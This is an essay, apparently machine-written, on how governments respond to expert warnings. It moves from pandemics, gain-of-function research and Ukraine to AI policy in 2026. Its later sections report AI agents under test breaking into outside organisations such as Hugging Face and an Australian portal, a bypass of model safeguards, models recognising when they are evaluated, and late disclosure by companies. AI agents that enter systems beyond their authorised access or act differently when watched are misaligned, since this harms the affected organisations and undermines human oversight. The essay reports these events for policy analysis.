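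In 2016 the British government simulated a flu pandemic and concluded that the country's plans could not cope with a severe one. Yet in October 2019 researchers ranked 195 countries by their readiness for epidemics and put the United States first and Britain second. In 2020 both had higher COVID death rates than most rich countries. Experts were right that a pandemic was coming but much less reliable about which countries would handle it well.

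Cost does not explain the neglect very well. In its next report, in September 2020, the Board estimated that adequate preparation would cost about $5 more per person each year, a tiny fraction of what the pandemic was costing. Nor did many officials deny that another pandemic would come. The trouble was that nobody could say when. If a severe pandemic has a 2% chance of starting in any given year (an invented figure), the chance of one during a four-year term is

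1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 8%

About 92% of governments that prepared would therefore leave office without having needed the preparations, and their opponents could call the money wasted. The Board gave no probability for the next few years. An honest forecast that this year's risk was 10%, not 2%, might have given a finance minister a reason to spend the money now, but making one would have required some sign that a pandemic was coming.

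### Gain-of-function research

Supporters of gain-of-function research say making viruses more dangerous in the laboratory helps scientists prepare for strains that may evolve naturally. Critics say an accident could start a pandemic and that scientists could learn as much from computer models. The critics' warning is much less certain than the ones about ozone and pandemics, because people disagree about how likely such an accident is and whether one has already happened.

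American policy began to change well before COVID. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) traces the controversy over this research to two 2011 studies, funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), of how H5N1 bird flu might spread through the air. In 2014, after unrelated accidents at government laboratories, the White House paused funding for certain experiments on the viruses that cause flu, SARS and MERS. In 2017 it allowed funding to resume for experiments that passed a special review. Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, reports that the health department's panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all go ahead unchanged.

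COVID made the danger easier to imagine but did not settle the argument. In 2024, the majority on a congressional subcommittee concluded that the virus probably came from a laboratory or research accident, while the minority said a natural origin was still plausible. In May 2025, President Trump ordered new restrictions, and the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) said accidents had "likely caused" the pandemic.

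The order gave officials 120 days to write a permanent policy. Within two days the NIH said it would accept no new applications for dangerous gain-of-function research, and in July it suspended funding for 40 projects. Critics complained that hardly any of these projects involved viruses, and that the list included bacteria and fungi that posed little risk. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist who has long campaigned against such research, said that the NIH's virology staff had "simply nullified" the order by not reporting the dangerous projects they were responsible for. If he is right, a president who believes a warning and acts on it may still have to rely on officials who don't believe it to carry out the order.

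The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) appeared on 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and requires an independent body to review experiments that might turn out to be dangerous. People and institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the NIH's director calls the policy the first explicit prohibition of such research.

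So Soares's 2022 verdict that campaigners had achieved almost nothing after COVID no longer holds for the United States. But the ban is much narrower than the worldwide one he had in mind. It does not cover research funded by private donors or other governments, and stopping private funding would take a new law. It is also unfinished, because the government has until 18 October 2026 to set up the review body, and CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gives mid-November as the planned start.

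The policy relies on judgments of probability but doesn't require anyone to give a number. Research has the "potential" for a dangerous result if experts would expect that result with "a non-trivial likelihood". A result they would consider possible but highly unlikely does not count. Scientists judge their own proposals first, and the review body can audit up to a quarter of those they declare harmless. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some supporters of tighter rules fear that the vague wording will make matters less clear. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the policy would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks (ASM, 2026). Reviewers could set a numerical limit on the probability of a dangerous result and use a well-calibrated predictor to judge whether an experiment exceeded it.

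The policy probably changed because two strong critics of the research, Jay Bhattacharya and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had taken charge of the NIH and the health department, not because the evidence about COVID's origin had improved. Concern about this research also did not carry over to other biological dangers. Trump told officials to revise a policy on screening customers who order genetic material that could be used to make biological weapons. Experts widely regard such screening as a basic safeguard. The revision was due in August 2025, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that it had still not appeared a year later.

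### Ukraine

From the autumn of 2021, the United States and Britain warned their allies that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine, and published an unusual amount of intelligence to support the warning. In early December, American officials told reporters that Russia was planning an offensive with as many as 175,000 troops. On 18 February 2022 President Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to attack, and the invasion began six days later.

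France and Germany knew about the troops too, but many of their officials thought Putin was bluffing. General Thierry Burkhard, who then led the French armed forces, told *Le Monde* in March 2022 that the Americans had been right. French intelligence had thought that conquering Ukraine would damage Russia so much that Putin would choose another option. The war did damage Russia enormously, but that prospect did not deter Putin.

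The American and British governments also had a credibility problem when they warned about Ukraine, because they had justified invading Iraq in 2003 with claims about weapons of mass destruction that turned out to be false. Their intelligence agencies could not release all their evidence without exposing sources, so allies had to take some of it on trust.

Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had another reason to play down the danger. In January 2022 he complained that talk of imminent war was causing panic and hurting the economy. That August he told the *Washington Post* that openly warning Ukrainians would have cost the country $7 billion a month from October 2021. He may have believed more of the warning than he admitted, but nobody outside his circle can say how much he doubted it and how much he thought acting on it publicly would do too much harm.

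The warnings did some good. Before the invasion, Britain and the United States sent anti-tank weapons to Ukraine, and Western governments prepared sanctions. But if the publicity had persuaded Putin to call off the attack, many people would have concluded that the Americans had been wrong again. American officials also expected Kyiv to fall within days, so their correct prediction of the invasion did not show that they could predict the course of the war.

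### What people remember about warnings

Researchers who study warnings think officials ignore them for more reasons than a lack of will, the common explanation. In *Warning about War* (2020), Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto treat a warning as an attempt to persuade. They find that whether officials notice and believe a warning about conflict depends greatly on their relationship with the person giving it. This fits Ukraine, where allies with the same information trusted the Americans to different degrees. It also suggests that a predictor's developers would have to build relationships with governments long before they had a warning to give.

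Hindsight makes ignored warnings look clearer than they were. Officials hear many warnings at once, and after a disaster everyone remembers the one that came true. Disasters that were prevented are easier to forget. Suppose governments received 100 accurate warnings and prevented 70 of the disasters. A historian who studied only the 30 disasters that happened would find that governments had failed to heed the warning every time. They would also miss the false warnings that everyone sensibly ignored, so they might overestimate how accurate warnings are.

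The European Environment Agency has studied both ignored warnings and false alarms. The first volume of its *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) describes dangers such as asbestos, on which officials took decades to act despite early evidence of harm. The second volume (2013) examines 88 cases that critics had called false alarms and finds only four clear ones. This is some evidence against the idea that regulators constantly overreact. But the 88 cases came from lists of alleged regulatory mistakes, so they don't show how often warnings are false.

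One of the four real false alarms was the 1976 warning of a swine flu pandemic. The American government vaccinated more than 40 million people, then stopped when the pandemic failed to appear and some of those vaccinated developed a rare paralysing illness. A government that restricted AI agents after a warning might also be criticised for acting on a false alarm, even if the restriction had worked. Supporters of the ozone treaty can answer that criticism more easily because scientists understand the chemistry well enough to estimate the damage the treaty prevented.

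### Credibility against cost

Four cases chosen partly because they are famous cannot show how often governments heed warnings. They also cannot fully separate the effect of a warning's credibility from the effect of the cost of acting on it. In the mid-1980s, just before governments restricted CFCs, the scientific evidence against the chemicals grew stronger and the substitutes for them improved, so either could have been the reason governments acted.

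These cases suggest that neither a credible warning nor a low cost is enough to make governments act. Governments underprepared for pandemics even though almost every expert expected them and better preparation would have cost only an extra $5 per person. Preparation may have been neglected because it had no deadline and no powerful supporters, whereas by 1987 the largest CFC manufacturer stood to gain from a treaty.

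A more credible forecaster would probably have made the most difference to Ukraine's allies. Some of them distrusted US intelligence because of Iraq, and a long public record of accurate forecasts might have reassured them. Zelensky would still have feared a panic. With gain-of-function research, a better forecaster might have narrowed the dispute about accidents, but would still have faced resistance from scientists who did not want to lose their funding.

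A forecast alone did not persuade governments in any of the four cases to accept a restriction as burdensome as one on AI agents might be. The case closest to a success began with limits on spray cans, which people could easily give up, and governments tightened the limits as substitutes improved. Someone using a predictor to change policy might therefore do better to ask which small restriction would reduce the risk with the least burden than to ask for a more precise estimate of the catastrophe.

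## How governments have responded to warnings about AI

Scientists have warned governments about AI catastrophes since at least 2023, without support from a trusted predictor. In May of that year, Bengio, Hinton and the heads of several leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That November, the United States, China and more than 20 other countries met at Bletchley Park in Britain and agreed that advanced AI could do serious, even catastrophic, harm. Governments' actions since then show how much expert warnings can achieve on their own.

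### Two scientific panels

The Bletchley meeting led to the International AI Safety Report, a review of research on the risks of general-purpose AI. Bengio, its chair, presented the first edition at the start of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, according to Free Malaysia Today's *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025). The safety report gave no probability that people would lose control of AI and said experts disagreed widely about how likely this was in the next several years.

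The second edition came out in February 2026. About 100 experts contributed to its 220 pages, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). They warned that safety tests were getting harder because AI systems increasingly recognise when someone is studying them, but they recommended no specific policies. Bengio hoped the report would start serious conversations at a summit in India that month, but he did not expect treaties to result.

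In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created another body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. It appointed 40 experts from 37 countries, including two from the United States, two from China and one from Russia. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Members serve as individuals. The panel covers only non-military AI and may inform policy but not prescribe it.

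Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, but the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) states that its findings need no UN review or approval. However, Ressa told reporters that the panel included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). The panel could hardly agree on a probability of catastrophe under that rule, because informed people's estimates have differed 250-fold.

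In its first report, in July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote that AI's abilities were improving faster than methods of managing the risks, and that this gap "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It also described an "evidence dilemma", in which officials need evidence to make decisions but may get it too late. In September the panel published a brief on the Hugging Face break-in, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The brief reviews how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage danger, and leaves the choice of policy to governments. It gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control.

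When Ressa said the world "can no longer say we did not know", governments still didn't know how likely a catastrophe was or how much a restriction would reduce the risk. The record since 2023 therefore shows only how governments respond to warnings without numbers. Nobody has yet tried giving them the paired forecasts a predictor would offer, which would estimate the risk with and without a restriction.

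It is hard to trace any law to either body, and the panel's work has so far led mostly to talks. According to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page, the July report was meant to give governments a common starting point for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva that month. The next annual report will inform a second dialogue in New York in May 2027. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that the General Assembly has also scheduled an informal meeting for 15 December to build support for the New York dialogue.

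### Warnings, incidents and responses in 2026

| Date | Warning or incident | Response |
|---|---|---|
| February | Second International AI Safety Report | |
| June | Someone reports a way round the safeguards on two Anthropic models | The US government tells Anthropic to cut off foreign users |
| July | UN panel's first report; OpenAI and Anthropic disclose that agents under test broke into outside organisations | First Global Dialogue in Geneva |
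| August | Investigators publish details of the Hugging Face break-in | The EU gains powers to enforce its rules on general-purpose AI, and uses them |
| September | Employees resign with warnings; Anthropic's chief executive calls for a slowdown; Australia announces a break-in to a government portal | The United States and China agree to a dialogue; six companies sign a White House accord |
| October | More than 400 scientists ask for an international body | The EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic; US agencies publish voluntary practices |
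| November | A cyberattack, apparently using AI, hits Britain's benefits department | Australia publishes recommendations; Trump and Xi meet; Britain announces an AI Cabinet Committee |
| January 2027 | | Reporting laws take effect in New York and Illinois |

The break-ins by the companies' own agents happened during testing or research, before the systems reached customers. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that after OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic checked more than 140,000 of its test runs and found three incidents in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. That is roughly one incident for every 47,000 runs. If a forecaster had predicted that rate, many officials would probably have called it negligible.

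Governments often learned about these incidents late. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that after OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had got into an Australian portal for health statistics, the company waited a month to tell the government, then sent an email to a general public inbox. OpenAI has since apologised to Australia, and an Australian review found that the agent had not accessed sensitive personal data. Google waited nearly two months to reveal that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's tests, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked.

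### Reporting a break-in and preventing one

Most of the binding rules require companies to report incidents. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Starting in January, New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours. But Fischer and Presta find that all three states define these incidents so narrowly that none of the known break-ins has clearly qualified. No federal law clearly requires a report, and the main American law against hacking applies only to someone who intended to break in.

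In the EU, developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents without undue delay. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in, but the AI Office, which enforces these rules, thought the company had disclosed too little. By October the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers a model that a company is still testing. A Commission official told reporters that the Act doesn't apply during tests but does once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face (quoted in Italian in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). By mid-October the Commission had only asked for information and had found no breach. If it isn't satisfied with a company's answers, it can evaluate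 the model itself. The Act also lets it ask a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, which would be much closer to a restriction.

In June 2026, before the break-ins became public, the US government told Anthropic to stop foreigners from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a reported way to bypass their safeguards. This was the nearest thing to a binding restriction that year. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. This shows that a government can get a leading model switched off quickly. But the order only limited who could use two existing models and did not stop Anthropic from building more capable ones. Biometric Update says the order also raised questions about what evidence the government had and how anyone could review it. A public forecast from a trusted predictor might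 have answered some of these questions.

Reporting rules apply only after something has gone wrong. Biometric Update describes a paper by Federico Fusco, a researcher at Alfaisal University, who wants developers to tell a regulator confidentially when a model has serious hacking abilities. He also wants developers to assess and reduce the risk, but he doesn't propose requiring a licence.

In their October letter, scientists ask for an international body to standardise how companies contain AI under test and to record every failure. Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, notes that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had already floated a "technology stability board" that would also regulate testing and the release of models. Regulating only releases would not have prevented the summer's break-ins, because the agents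 responsible were still being tested. To prevent another break-in like these, a restriction would have to cover what companies do in their own laboratories.

### Why Washington relies on promises

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to set up four layers of controls and audits. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for advanced AI. In October, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). A week earlier, a White House task force had called on companies to disclose incidents immediately.

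President Trump has given reasons for refusing to go further. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, and thinks rules would destroy its potential. He is proud that the United States leads the world in the technology. He calls it "almost completely good" but accepts that it has "some bad elements" and that "we have to be careful".

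Trump does not deny that there is a danger, but he thinks the benefits of AI are much larger and that regulation would throw them away. A forecast that put the risk high enough could challenge his belief about the benefits, and a pair of forecasts could test his belief about regulation by showing what a particular rule would achieve. Neither would address his objection to "globalist" rules, and a predictor built jointly by several governments might even strengthen it.

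The US dialogue with China might give the two governments a more similar picture of the danger. Berkowitz (2026) reported the agreement in late September in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would cover how to test advanced models, how to keep human judgment in control, and a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. These aims don't include inspecting each other's data centres, so neither government would learn much about whether the other was holding back on AI development.

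After Trump met Xi in November, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. They did not put this in any written statement. Even if both sides keep to it, the agreement does not limit how capable an agent either country builds.

Some American politicians want much stronger restrictions. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that people might lose control of superintelligence. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared it and used the occasion to call on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She would need a majority to pass either measure.

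### Whether the warnings serve the companies

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development of advanced AI, and OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk supported him. Sceptics suspect that large companies talk up the danger to make their products sound powerful, or to get rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Bengio rejects this, saying that a slowdown would "cost them financially" (quoted in The News International, *AI regulation could be nearing dramatic shift*, 2026).

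His reply is strongest when the rule would slow the companies down. It is weaker for compulsory audits, because a company with billions in revenue can easily pay for them and a start-up may not be able to. A large company might therefore lose money from a slowdown but gain from compulsory audits. To judge its motives, an official would have to look at which rules it supports, and whether it still supports them once there is a draft bill.

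Some of the people giving warnings have much less to gain. AFP (2026) reported in mid-September that workers at major AI companies had resigned over the danger, and many of the scientists who signed the October letter work at universities. A self-serving warning can also be true. DuPont stood to profit from a treaty on CFCs, which were in fact destroying the ozone layer.

LawZero could face a similar accusation, now that Canada and Germany have announced up to C$300 million for it. Bengio's many roles could also be a problem, because he chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel, sits on the EU's group of scientific experts and signed the October letter. A sceptical minister could fairly say that warnings from these four sources are not independent, and would know that Bengio's LawZero had built the predictor.

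### What moved governments

Many officials seem to have reacted to the incidents. In *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, Dempsey credits them with setting off a "policy and regulatory whirlwind". In *AI*, Parekh (2026) relayed a *New York Times* report in late September and described governments as mostly "debating, drafting and waiting". Both descriptions fit, because much of the response consisted of investigations, proposals and lawsuits. Some of it had little to do with agents. For example, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, accusing it of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety.

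Australia is the clearest case of an incident leading to a policy proposal. Its government had access to the same scientific reports as other governments. On 24 September it announced the break-in to its own portal, and seven weeks later it published 18 recommendations from its investigation. According to UA.News' *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming a Threat to National Security* (2026), they include mandatory reporting of dangerous AI behaviour and changes to criminal law. These remain recommendations, and none would limit how capable an agent may be.

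On 3 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that malware using AI was "highly likely" to feature in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028. Later that month, hackers attacked the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, ordered a rapid assessment of cyber defences across government and announced an AI Cabinet Committee, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026). He also proposed an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", for Britain's presidency of the G20 next year.

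The attack seems to have done more than the forecast to produce the assessment of cyber defences, but Burnham may already have planned the committee and the compact. It is also unclear how much AI contributed to the attack. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, points out that other official statements were more cautious than Burnham's, and that Burnham did not say whether people had used AI as a tool or an agent had carried out the attack on its own. People hacking with AI and agents escaping their developers' control are different dangers that might need different laws.

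Bengio expects incidents and public concern to bring much stronger action. In September he compared the situation to early 2020, when governments moved quickly once they realised that public safety was in danger, and said "we are, I think, nearing that point". The comparison supports the view that governments can act fast, but they had neglected years of warnings about a pandemic and imposed lockdowns after people had begun to die. It is therefore stronger evidence that visible harm persuades governments than that forecasts do. So far the break-ins have done no harm on that scale.

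The companies' change of position may have shaped the American response more than the incidents did. Trump hosted the signing of the accord less than three weeks after Amodei's call, and the companies had to agree to its terms. But some of the same companies had also supported slowing down, and Trump still refused to require them to. That suggests industry lobbying isn't the only obstacle to a restriction in the United States, though the evidence is limited because a company can endorse a slowdown in principle and fight a law that would enforce one. Companies can also slow down voluntarily. Anthropic has since said it is delaying its next model to make it safer and more secure, according to Mint's *How to stop doomscrolling about AI*.

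The order of events rules out some explanations. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and California passed its law in 2025, so neither was a response to the 2026 incidents, although years of expert warnings may have contributed to both. Solomon had already suggested his board when the scientists published their letter. The EU's enforcement powers began on 2 August, a date set in the Act, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The AI Office sent those requests two weeks before Amodei called for a slowdown.

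Scientific advice may have influenced the EU investigation. Punto Informatico reports that the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic on the advice of its expert group, which met on 9 October. But those requests cover much the same subjects as the August requests, whose recipients the Commission has not named. If they are the same requests, the October meeting cannot have prompted them.

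It is much harder to show that one event did cause another, because so much happened in the autumn. Suppose governments would have announced something about AI in 70% of weeks anyway, and in 90% of weeks after a letter that influenced them. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a letter had mattered, and then saw an announcement within a week, should raise that estimate only to 56%. In a quiet year, when the figures might be 10% and 50%, the same observation would raise it to 83%. (All these percentages are invented.)

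Warnings alone cannot explain why governments responded differently, because every government could read the same scientific reports and knew about the same major break-ins. The EU used legal powers, Australia's investigators recommended compulsory reporting, and the United States relied on promises. Most of the companies that would bear the cost of a restriction are based in the United States, which fits Bengio's view that governments are afraid of falling behind. But the EU was readier to regulate technology companies long before any of their agents broke out, which could also explain the difference.
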